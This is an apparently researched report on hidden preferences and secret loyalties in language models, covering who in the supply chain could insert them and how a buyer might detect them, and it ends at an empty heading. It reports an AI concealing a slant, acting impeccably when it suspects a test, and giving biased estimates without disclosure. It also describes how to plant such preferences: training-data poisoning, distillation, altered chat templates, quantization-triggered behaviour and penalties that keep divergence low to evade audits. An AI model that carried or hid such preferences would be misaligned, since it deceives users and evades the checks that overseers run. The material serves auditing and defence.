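# Hidden Preferences in Language Models: Who in the Supply Chain Can Insert Them and How to Detect Them

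## What a hidden preference is and how a model reaches its users

A hidden preference in a language model is a tendency to favour some entity or viewpoint, such as a brand, a politician, a state or one side of a dispute, only when the relevant topic comes up. Nobody has disclosed this tendency to the people who rely on the model. Language models now recommend products, retrieve information and screen job candidates, so even a slight preference can influence many decisions. A model's supply chain includes everyone who supplies, trains, changes, stores, distributes or serves it before it reaches its users. The chain often spans several organisations, and a hidden preference can enter at any of them.

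Suppose a food-delivery company hires a contractor to supply a model that answers its customers. The contractor downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the trained parameters) and trains it further on support conversations. The delivered model handles refunds, late orders and allergy questions much as the original would. But when a customer asks what to drink with a pizza, it recommends the same orange soda nearly every time, and this appears nowhere in the contractor's paperwork. The company must decide whether to accept the model without knowing that it should ask about drinks.

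The company is invented, but the model is close to a real one. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) describe the same commercial arrangement in *Distill to Detect*. For their experiments, they gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, an undisclosed preference for Fanta. They chose Fanta because the original model did not already lean towards it, so any preference they measured would come from their training. Below, "base model" means the known model the contractor started from, and "suspected model" means the one the company received, whether or not anything is wrong with it.

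### From web text to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers. The numbers it computes along the way, as it processes a particular text, are its activations, and these differ from text to text. At the end of the computation every token in the vocabulary has a score $z$, known as a logit, and a standard formula turns the scores into output probabilities:

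$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, "cola" with a logit of 2.2 and "orange" with a logit of 0. Their probabilities are then about 0.90 and 0.10. Software draws one token with these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. If further training raises the logit of "orange" to 1.8, its probability rises to about 0.40. Mechanically, a preference for a soda is a shift like this in contexts where sodas come up.

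The weights acquire such leanings during pretraining, when a developer collects a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and trains the model to predict the next token. The resulting model completes text and does not yet answer questions, but its completions already favor some brands over others. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) tested the pretrained model behind Tulu 3 8B, an openly documented chat model. Given the opening "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", the model continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples. Given "A well-known web browser is", it continued with Chrome in 10.

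Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers usually do it in rounds: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and often reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Parikh followed three open training pipelines through these rounds and measured how readily each model picked a specialist brand over the market leader. Supervised fine-tuning mostly did not change this much. Preference training raised the specialist brand's share by 11, 16 and 24 percentage points, but a search of 260,000 of the preference pairs for one pipeline found only three preferred answers that recommended the brand. A round of training can thus change which brand a model recommends even when the data hardly mention brands. The exact stage at which this happens is less certain, because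 all three pipelines come from one laboratory and, in one of them, the shift appeared in the probabilities well before it appeared in sampled answers.

The contractor does one more round of fine-tuning, which need not change all the weights. The contractor can instead train an adapter, a small set of parameters added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The most common design, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 parameters, less than 1% of the matrix's roughly 16.8 million. The contractor can deliver the adapter as a separate file or merge it into the weights, in which case the buyer receives a complete model with no separate adapter.

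Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers use it to get a cheap model that behaves like an expensive one, but the student can also pick up the teacher's preferences. Talaei and colleagues made their Fanta model this way. The teacher was the base model with an added instruction to name Fanta as its favourite soda. Without being given that instruction, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on number sequences that have nothing to do with drinks.

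The finished weights usually go through three more steps before they reach the customer. Compression stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 16, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, but this slightly changes its answers. A model hub such as Hugging Face stores the files for others to download, including copies that third parties have altered and uploaded again. A hosting provider then runs the model on its servers and returns the answers. The host can also place a system prompt, a block of instructions that the customer does not see, before every message. One sentence in the system prompt was enough to turn the base model into the Fanta-naming teacher, so a host can produce the same behaviour without changing the weights.

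### What an examiner can see

With black-box access, an examiner can send questions and read answers. Gray-box access adds the output probabilities. White-box access adds the weights and activations. The food-delivery company holds the suspected model's files and can download the base model, so it has white-box access to both. If the contractor had kept the suspected model on its own servers and offered only a chat interface, the company would have only black-box access to it.

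A contract that lists files and permissions is safer than one that relies on these terms, because authors define them differently. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, allow grey-box access to include some activations, and they put information about how a system was developed in a separate category, "outside-the-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data as part of white-box access, and uses "grey-box" for someone who has logs, system prompts and records of tool use but no model internals. Under that definition, the company does not have white-box access, because it has the weights but not the contractor's training data.

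### Measuring how far two models differ

Gray-box access makes it possible to say how much the contractor's training changed the model's behaviour on a given text. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write $P(v)$ for the probability that the base model gives to token $v$ as the next token, and $Q(v)$ for the suspected model's probability:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

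The result is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In the soda example the base gives "cola" 0.90 and "orange" 0.10, while the suspected model gives them 0.60 and 0.40:

$$0.90\,\ln\frac{0.90}{0.60} + 0.10\,\ln\frac{0.10}{0.40} \approx 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226 \text{ nats}$$

Swapping the two models gives a divergence of 0.311, so a careful report states which order it used. On a question about a refund, the base model might give two tokens probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, and the suspected model 0.69 and 0.31. The divergence is then about 0.0002 nats, roughly a thousandth of the figure for drinks.

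A model with a hidden preference can diverge very little, on average, from its base. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of the open-weight Qwen-2.5 models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician when the user already held extreme views. Over ordinary chatbot conversations, the average divergence from the base was less than 0.006 nats in every one of their main models. A change from an even split between two tokens to 55–45 is a divergence of 0.005 nats. The small average was partly deliberate, since their training penalised divergence on this sort of conversation, and anyone who wants to hide a preference can apply the same penalty. Averaging also makes a change at a single token hard to see. A token with a divergence of 0.226 nats, among a thousand tokens otherwise unchanged, adds only about 0.0002 to the mean.

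### Preference rate and leakage rate

KL divergence measures how much two models differ, but not whether the difference concerns sodas or punctuation. Finding that out requires counting answers, which Talaei and colleagues do in two ways. The preference rate is the share of answers that name the favoured thing when the question is about the relevant topic, and they measured it with 50 questions. The leakage rate is the share that name it when the question is about an unrelated subject, and they measured it with 60 open-ended questions.

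Here are invented counts for the food-delivery company, with a third model whose trainer was less careful:

| Model | Answers naming the soda, of 50 on drinks | Preference rate | Answers naming the soda, of 60 on other subjects | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 8% | 0 | 0% |
| Suspected model | 41 | 82% | 1 | 2% |
| Careless version | 48 | 96% | 21 | 35% |

Anyone who chatted with the careless version for ten minutes would notice that it brings up orange soda in conversations about lost parcels. The suspected model has nearly as strong a preference, but a tester who draws every question from refund tickets will see only its leakage rate, which is about the same as the base model's. The comparison should also include the base model's 8%, because every model names some soda when asked for one, so only the rise from 8% to 82% needs explaining.

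Both figures are crude. A keyword count includes answers that advise against the soda as well as answers that recommend it. Zero hits in 60 questions is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true leakage rate as high as nearly 5%.

Producing a model with a high preference rate and a low leakage rate takes no special skill. When Talaei and colleagues tracked both rates during training, the preference rate rose first, while the leakage rate stayed near zero for a period they call the stealth window. They saved the model during this window, at step 36 for Fanta.

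### Backdoors, loyalties, policies and accidents

Hidden preferences overlap with several related ideas, including backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Joe Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes the standard case, in which the attacker fixes both the trigger string and the resulting output during training. The soda preference also has a fixed output, but it appears when customers raise a subject that they bring up themselves every day, whereas a secret string may never occur in a conversation until the attacker types it. The distinction is not sharp, because a whole topic can also serve as a trigger.

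In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) say a model has a secret loyalty when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. This definition doesn't specify whether anyone intended the loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper by the research organisation Forethought, counts only loyalties that someone caused intentionally. The narrower definition is more useful here because it separates deliberate acts from accidents.

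The paper classifies secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the behaviour appears, from one attacker-defined trigger to a continuous assessment of every context. Action-space breadth is how freely the model can choose its actions, from one predetermined action to whatever it selects as useful to the principal. A password that produces one fixed sentence is narrow on both. The orange soda preference has somewhat broader activation, since any question about drinks triggers it, but its action is still narrow. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a hypothetical loyalty to Kim Jong Un that has no effect on 99% of queries but nudges conversations about sanctions or nuclear policy towards Pyongyang's framing. Its topics are limited, but the model must work out which nudges would help. The customer-service model,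 at the broad end of both dimensions, would look for openings in every conversation. It might steer a catering order, handle complaints about a rival drink more generously than complaints about the favoured one, and behave impeccably whenever the exchange looked like a test.

If the soda's maker paid the contractor, the maker is a principal and the preference serves its interests. But Joe Kwon warns against reading much into a mere favourite. Researchers have trained models to name the United Kingdom as their favourite country, and he thinks such a model is far from one that plans covertly on Britain's behalf. Experiments by Lamerton and Roger suggest that more complex preferences are also harder for an attacker to instil. A fixed-trigger backdoor activated about 100% of the time within a thousand training samples, while the loyalty to a politician that they trained on some 60,000 conversations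 appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it.

A disclosed policy can produce the same answers as a hidden preference. If the company sells only one soda and its terms of service say that the assistant promotes it, nothing is hidden. Kwon and colleagues likewise distinguish hidden loyalties from those a developer documents in a model spec, its published description of how the model should behave, which customers, competitors and regulators can read and object to. A preference can also be disclosed to one party and hidden from another, as when a contractor tells the company about the soda but the company doesn't tell its customers.

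Finally, some biases are unintended. As far as anyone can tell, these include the shifts towards specialist brands that Parikh traced. They may also include one that *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports. When asked how likely the AI bubble is to pop, Claude models gave lower probabilities if the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, their developer, than if the user was thinking of investing in OpenAI, and they rarely disclosed that this had affected the estimate. Betley and colleagues suggest weaknesses in training as the cause. Such a bias is visible only when one compares answers to two versions of the question, so a training process that scores answers one at a time has trouble penalising it.

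### Why intent matters less to the examiner than to the lawyer

An unintended bias is still a hidden preference if it appears on one topic, is absent elsewhere and is undisclosed. The contractor's intent changes neither the recommendation the customer gets nor the count of 41 answers out of 50. Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, similarly argue that concealed links between a trigger and a behaviour need a neutral name that describes the mechanism, because developers also build them for protection, such as releasing restricted knowledge only to users with a credential.

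Blame depends almost entirely on intent. A company can sue or dismiss a contractor who took money from a soda maker, and that prospect may deter others, but no penalty deters a training algorithm. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay that distinguishes the source of a model's motivation from its content, identifies two ways intent also affects the search for a hidden preference. A person who tampers with a model needs access somewhere in the supply chain, and may leave traces in logs, data files and revision histories that an accident would not. But a person can also learn which tests the buyer will run and adjust the model until it passes them. Checks on files and staff do nothing about accidents, so the essay concludes that the trained model itself needs an audit.

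According to the same essay, the more prominent the object of a loyalty is in ordinary training data, the weaker the evidence that someone inserted it. A tilt towards the market-leading soda therefore proves little. In Parikh's survey of 102 models, soda is one of the categories where the brand models recommend when pressed is also the one they name first. A strong tilt towards a smaller brand, absent from the base model and present after the contractor's training, is harder to attribute to chance. In other product categories, though, ordinary preference training moved models towards less obvious brands without anyone asking for it.

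## Listing who could have inserted a preference

The food-delivery company has a contract only with the contractor, but the soda preference could have come from several other parties. The contractor did not write the web text the base model was trained on. It may have bought the support conversations, and it may have downloaded the base model from someone other than the model's developer. By listing everyone who had access, the examiner can work out which records to ask for and which comparisons would reveal nothing.

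A chat template, listed in the table below, is a small program shipped with the model that converts a conversation into the text format used in its training.

| Actor | Access it needs | What it could insert | Who could notice | Trace that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers of web text | A website, or a comment form on someone else's | A lean towards a brand or claim in the pretrained model; a backdoor | Site moderators; the developer's data team | The pages in public web archives and in the developer's corpus |
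| Original developer and its employees | Training code, data and weights | Anything training can produce | Colleagues who review code and data | Internal logs and revision histories, closed to buyers |
| Data suppliers and human raters | The right to write example answers or to choose between answers | A preference or backdoor in the fine-tuned model | The trainer; other raters of the same answers | The delivered examples and ratings, with the worker's identity |
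| Fine-tuning contractor | The base weights and control of further training | A preference with little leakage; a backdoor | The buyer, by comparison with the base | Changed weights and output probabilities; data and logs that the contractor holds |
| Owner of a distillation teacher | A model whose outputs someone else trains on | The teacher's own preferences | The student's trainer, by testing the teacher | Stored outputs; the teacher's name and version |
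| People who merge, compress or re-upload models | A public copy of the model and an account on a hub | Altered weights; an altered chat template; a behaviour that compression activates | Anyone who compares the file with the original | A file that differs from the original; the upload history |
| Hosts | Control of the server | Any instruction in the system prompt or chat template; a different model | The host's staff; customers only through answers | Server settings and logs; the weights stay as they were |

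Researchers have tested many of these routes with backdoors but fewer with preferences, and results for one may not hold for the other. A backdoor's trigger is often a string that appears nowhere else in the training data, so no other document trains the model to respond to it differently. Soda brands appear in much ordinary text, which probably weakens the effect of whatever an attacker adds.

### Before the base model exists

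Anyone can put a page on the web, and developers collect too many pages for anyone to read them all. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents an attacker would have to plant. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team pretrained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. They repeated each configuration three times. A hundred documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016%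 of the training tokens.

Besides gibberish, Souly and colleagues tested a switch from English to German and, in fine-tuning, compliance with harmful requests. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. All of these behaviors were set off by a trigger, so the results don't show that 250 web pages can make a model prefer a particular soda.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested both triggers and preferences in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which they controlled 0.1%, and then trained the models as chatbots on clean data. Three of their attacks used a trigger. The fourth used no trigger, only planted dialogues that favoured one product in comparisons, for example HP printers over Epson. After the clean training, the chatbots still measurably favoured the planted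 products. But 0.1% is a lot of text, a billion tokens for every trillion in the training data. *Layer of Truth* (2025) similarly reports that false statements added during continued pretraining changed a model's answers across several question formats and, more weakly, in other languages.

Planted text also has to reach the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often comments under web pages would get through. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers draw on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In their own copies of these pages they replaced real comments with planted ones, then applied the published filters behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the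 filters:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

An attempt to plant text on a random page thus has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. This estimate could be too high, because some sites block automated comments in ways that are not visible in a saved copy of the page. Planted advertisements would almost never reach the training data, because the text that crawlers extract does not contain them.

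Graf and colleagues pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data with planted text that favoured one of two rival brands, such as Citroën over Renault. They then used 20 new comparisons to check which brand each model assigned a higher probability of being the better one. With 0.1% of the tokens planted, the largest model favoured the planted brand 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model of the same size. After instruction tuning on clean data, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift towards the planted brand after this tuning, and the largest kept less than 15%.

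The two teams agree that web text can shift a pretrained model's preferences without any trigger. It is less clear how much of that shift remains in a finished chatbot. A shift of two or three points would count as measurable by Zhang and colleagues' standard, but few customers would notice it. The teams used different chat training, and neither tested a model with more than 7 billion parameters.

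The 0.13% can't be compared directly with the 0.1%, because it is a share of pages, not tokens. A planted comment averages under 40 words, so if an average page runs to 1,000 tokens, comments on every page that accepts them would supply only about 0.007% of the tokens. That is still more than the lowest share Graf and colleagues tried, 0.001%, which moved their largest model by 11 points before instruction tuning and by 2 points after it.

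Their figures also suggest that the number of planted tokens may matter more than their share of the data for preferences too. About 260,000 planted tokens moved the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points, and about 280,000 moved the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1 points, although they made up only one-tenth the share of its data. These token counts are calculated from the model sizes. The experiment was not designed to compare the effects of number and share, and other pairs of model sizes fit the pattern less well.

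A developer could look for planted comments by comparing copies of the same page from different crawls, as Graf and colleagues propose. A buyer can do this only if the developer publishes its corpus. Some developers rewrite web text with a language model to improve its quality, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived rewriting in Graf and colleagues' test. Odder strings, such as triggers that make a model output gibberish, did not survive. Some publishers, including the pro-Russian Pravda network, already mass-produce web text that may influence models.

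A behaviour can be planted in a model without appearing in its training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) did this with secret responses in models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The planted texts looked unrelated to the secret, but training on them changed the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret would have. Less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough. The method is meant to let dataset owners check whether someone trained on their data. Each secret was a random answer of one to five tokens to a random prompt, and whoever planted it had to know the model's architecture and tokenizer. Such secrets are very different from a preference for a brand of orange soda, but the result still means that failing to find the brand's name in the training data does not rule out planting.

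The original developer's employees can insert a preference directly, because they control the code, the data and the weights. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) trained models that summarise, translate or generate text to give their output a chosen slant whenever the input mentioned a chosen name. A summary of an article about some company, for instance, would come out positive. Accuracy scores hardly changed, and the slant carried over to models that others trained from the altered one. Ordinary users type such names, so this is closer to a hidden preference than the gibberish trigger of Souly and colleagues. If the developer built in the slant, the base model has it too, so the food-delivery company will not find it by comparing the base model with the suspected one.

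Developers also pay people to write example answers and to judge which of two answers is better. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate this workforce, and that the practicality of doing so has received less study than web poisoning. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the behaviour again depended on a trigger. There is little evidence on how a few dishonest raters could affect a model's brand preferences. Searching the ratings for brand names could also miss the cause, as Parikh's results suggest. Recording who rated what would be more useful, because if several people judge the same pairs, one who consistently favours a brand will stand out.

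### Between the base model and the delivery

The contractor can choose all of the training data and doesn't have to disguise any of it to pass its own checks. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) studied an adversary in this position in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, running more than 1,000 evaluations. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, an older open-weight model from Meta, to sound positive or negative about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Some versions were meant to do so when the prompt contained particular words, and others whenever the topic came up. Poisoned examples made up 5% to 100% of the training data. A second language model then rated the answers for negativity from 0 to 1. The unmodified model scored 0.13.

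Topic-based methods worked better than word-based ones for negative slants. The best topic-based method scored about 0.5 on all three subjects, while no word-based method exceeded 0.37. It did not lower accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so a buyer who only ran benchmarks would not have noticed the slant. The highest score overall, 0.61, came from a model whose MMLU accuracy fell from 46% to 21%, which is worse than guessing.

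Positive slants barely registered, with a best score of 0.10. Das and colleagues suggest that the model was already positive about these subjects, and they found that it assigned lower probability to the positive training answers than to the negative ones. The scale may also be part of the reason, since it measures only negativity and leaves almost no room below 0.13. The result is therefore weak evidence that a contractor would struggle to make a model favour a soda. Talaei and colleagues did get a model to pick one brand out of several, which is a different task from making it sound more enthusiastic. The negative results still matter for the food-delivery company, because a contractor might promote orange soda by making the model disparage cola, and a tester who counts only recommendations would undercount that.

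Das and colleagues also tried two ways of removing the slant that don't require knowing the topic. CROW retrains the suspected model so that its activations change more consistently from layer to layer. It left some of the strongest negative slants in place and lowered MMLU scores substantially. CleanGen runs a clean reference model alongside the suspected one and replaces tokens to which the suspected model gives a disproportionately high probability. It brought the slant scores much closer to the original 0.13 and reduced accuracy only slightly, but it requires keeping two models in memory. The food-delivery company could use the base model as the reference, provided the base model is clean.

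An honest contractor can also pass on a preference from a teacher model. If the contractor used a larger commercial model to write the support conversations, that model's owner could slant them by adding an instruction that the contractor never sees. The owner needs no access to the contractor's systems, only a customer who trains on the model's answers. The most effective method in Das and colleagues' experiments had GPT-4 write slanted answers under an added instruction, and they credit its success to the quality of that text. In those experiments, though, the attacker was the person doing the training, not the teacher's owner.

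In the simple case, the generated conversations mention the soda, and anyone who counts the brands in them will find it. But the preference can also pass through unrelated text, as it did with the Fanta model. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In that case, the useful records show which teacher model and version the contractor used, and whether the contractor ever asked it about drinks.

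### After the training ends

Many people download open-weight models from someone other than the developer. In 2023 the company Mithril Security altered the open-weight model GPT-J to state false historical facts and uploaded it to Hugging Face as PoisonGPT. SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown* reports that the altered model passed benchmarks and answered normally in most contexts. Because the demonstration altered facts rather than preferences, it mainly showed that a modified model could be published and look ordinary. Someone who redistributes a model can make a change as small as editing a few neurons. SC Media also quotes a warning from OWASP, an organisation that publishes software-security guidance, that most models come without a cryptographic signature. Without one, users often have only a download count or a familiar username to judge a model by.

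A model file can also change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Developers usually release weights at full precision, and volunteers then make many of the compressed files that people run. GGUF, a popular format for these files, bundles the chat template with the weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered only the template in 18 models from seven families. When a user included an ordinary phrase asking for a precise answer, the template added a hidden instruction to answer incorrectly but plausibly. Average accuracy on simple factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Accuracy stayed within about two points of normal when the phrase was absent or the template was clean. Each condition used 500 questions per model.

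Fogel and colleagues tested a trigger rather than a preference, but the step from one to the other is shorter here than it is for web text. The template gives the model an instruction to follow, as the system prompt did for the Fanta teacher, so it doesn't have to overcome what the model learned about brands from millions of documents. How often a model would follow such an instruction without mentioning it is an empirical question.

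Hugging Face's security scans raised no warning on the altered file that Fogel and colleagues documented, because they look for malware and unsafe code, and a template is plain text. Being plain text also makes a template one of the easiest items in the table to inspect. The added passage was under ten lines long, and a line-by-line comparison with the developer's published template exposes it. Many organisations edit templates for good reasons, so a difference is worth reading but doesn't by itself justify rejecting the file. An examiner who loads the weights into test software that supplies its own template will miss the change.

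Compression, which researchers call quantization, can hide a behaviour from anyone who tests only the uncompressed model. It rounds the weights, so different values can become the same. If a format keeps one decimal place, 0.31 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Two models can therefore behave differently at full precision and be identical after compression. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) showed this kind of hidden behaviour in classifiers. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) extended it to language models that look harmless when uploaded but misbehave once a user compresses them, for example by promoting McDonald's.

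The uploader needs no further access, because the user's own compression activates the behaviour. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) assumes this situation, with common 8-bit and 4-bit formats. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out that coarser compression can leave an attacker more room, since a wider range of weights rounds to the same value. In the McDonald's case, compression switches on the promotion of a brand, whereas a hidden preference depends on the topic. The case does not establish that an attacker could confine the promotion to questions about food. In either case, the precaution for a buyer is to test the exact file that will serve customers, at the precision at which it will run.

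A host can insert a preference without access to training. It can rewrite the system prompt between messages, edit the template, or answer from a cheaper model than the customer is paying for. Changes to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok have altered its answers to the public on political subjects. The model's weights don't change, so inspecting its files reveals nothing, and the evidence is in settings and logs that the host controls. But a host's instruction, unlike an altered template, is not distributed with the model, so a customer who also has the weights can run them on their own machine and compare its answers with the host's on the same questions.

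### Who stays on the list for the soda model

In the invented counts, the base model seldom names the soda and the suspected model usually does. If the company's copy of the base is genuine, this nearly rules out everyone who acted before the base was released. Web publishers and the developer's employees and raters all shaped the base, so a preference from any of them should normally appear in it too.

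The exception is a behaviour that stays dormant until someone fine-tunes the model. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes such models, including some that insert advertisements. An honest contractor who started from such a base would deliver a biased model without knowing it. In the paper's Llama model with about a billion parameters, compression to 4 bits also activated the advertising, while compression to 8 bits did not. As a partial check, the company can therefore compress its copy of the base to 4 bits and ask it about drinks. Even if the soda doesn't appear, the base could still contain the behaviour, since the result comes from one small model and one method of hiding it. The company could also fine-tune the base on its own harmless conversations and see whether the soda appears.

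Otherwise, the likely sources are the contractor, whoever sold it support conversations, the owner of any teacher model it used, and whoever uploaded the copy of the base model it started from. The company should ask for the training conversations, the name and version of any model that wrote them, the source of the base model file, and the training logs. Missing records would not prove bad intent, but they may leave the company unable to tell a dishonest contractor from a careless one.

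Comparing the chat template with the developer's original takes a few minutes, so it makes sense to do that before requesting anything from others. The company runs the suspected model on its own servers, so the list excludes outside hosts for now. If the company later moves the model to a hosting provider, it should add that provider to the list and ask the hosted version the same 50 questions about drinks.

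## Judging the risk from cases found in deployed systems

The best available evidence of how often anyone tampers with models comes from those already in public use, where users, journalists, companies and governments have noticed undisclosed leanings. A list of people who could have tampered with the soda model can't show this. The evidence is uneven, with some cases resting on one person's test and others on tens of thousands of prompts. The party responsible has usually been the developer rather than an outsider.

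### Two incidents at xAI

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes one exchange in which the question was about a baseball player's statistics. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, which directed the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's statement that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. xAI reversed the change and promised new checks on its employees. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI did not say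 what had happened to the people involved.

By xAI's account, someone deliberately wrote an instruction to slant the answers, though neither the person nor the motive is public. The company had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), and it has since published Grok's system prompts. Two such changes at one company in about three months is the closest any of these cases comes to giving a frequency. That count is little help in estimating how often people tamper with weights, which takes more work than editing a prompt. It also relies on xAI's own explanation, and a company embarrassed by its chatbot has an obvious reason to blame a rogue employee.

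People noticed the May instruction because it affected conversations about baseball. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer.

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, xAI's new model, sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on a controversial question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt by asking for a one-word answer on which side Grok supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict. He could see that the search query was limited to Musk's account. The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok's official instructions did not tell it to follow Musk's views.

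xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) also quotes, was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, knew that xAI had made it, and looked for what xAI or Musk had said so as to align itself with the company. xAI changed the system prompt to require independent analysis and said that a fix to the underlying model was on its way. The explanation is plausible, and nobody has shown that xAI trained the behaviour in on purpose. But outsiders cannot check it against the training data. They also don't know how often the behaviour occurred. Willison wrote "sometimes", while *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, in what appears to be a reference to the same case, describes a model that consulted one person's views "systematically". A single prompt can't settle which word is right.

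### Political slant in Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured political slant in Kimi K2 Thinking more carefully than anyone measured it in Grok. CAISI evaluated the open-weight model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025. It asked the model politically sensitive questions in four languages and calculated the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic, so testing only in English would have missed most of the effect.

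CAISI's later reports are less useful here. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) adds security and safeguards, but neither measures political slant. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) addresses a different subject. CAISI is also part of a government with a stake in the results. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, NIST quoted the Commerce Secretary presenting it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that this evaluation found DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as US models did.

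A newer test from outside government also found a slant, but a less uniform one. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of questions to about 25 current models for Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. Chinese models leaned further towards Beijing in Chinese than in English, and generally leaned less when told that a US company had deployed them. Most recent Chinese models rarely refused political questions and often endorsed the official position instead, so counting refusals will understate the slant. But some Chinese models sharply criticised the Chinese government, and some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated its narratives.

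Who is responsible depends on the part of the slant. Part of it is probably intended, since Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The rules are public, but a customer of an American firm that runs a Chinese model may never learn which model is answering or which rules shaped it. Another part can arise without the developer intending it. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Waight and colleagues found that American models also lean towards Beijing when asked in Chinese. Researchers attribute this to the large share of Chinese-language text that comes from state-run sources, according to The Gold Report's *The Surprising Way China's Censorship Is Shaping American AI*.

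The evidence conflicts on whether the slant in a Chinese base model survives further training, which matters to any company buying a model built on one. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the slant. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports the opposite result from the AI company CTGT, which trained a smaller model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence that they existed, while CTGT's model said the evidence showed they did. The two results may be compatible, because developers who build on a model start from its weights, whereas CTGT used only outputs, and for a purpose centred on financial reasoning. Ozerov found that some fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen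 models were less slanted than the originals, but the original slant still sometimes showed.

### Worse code for disfavoured clients

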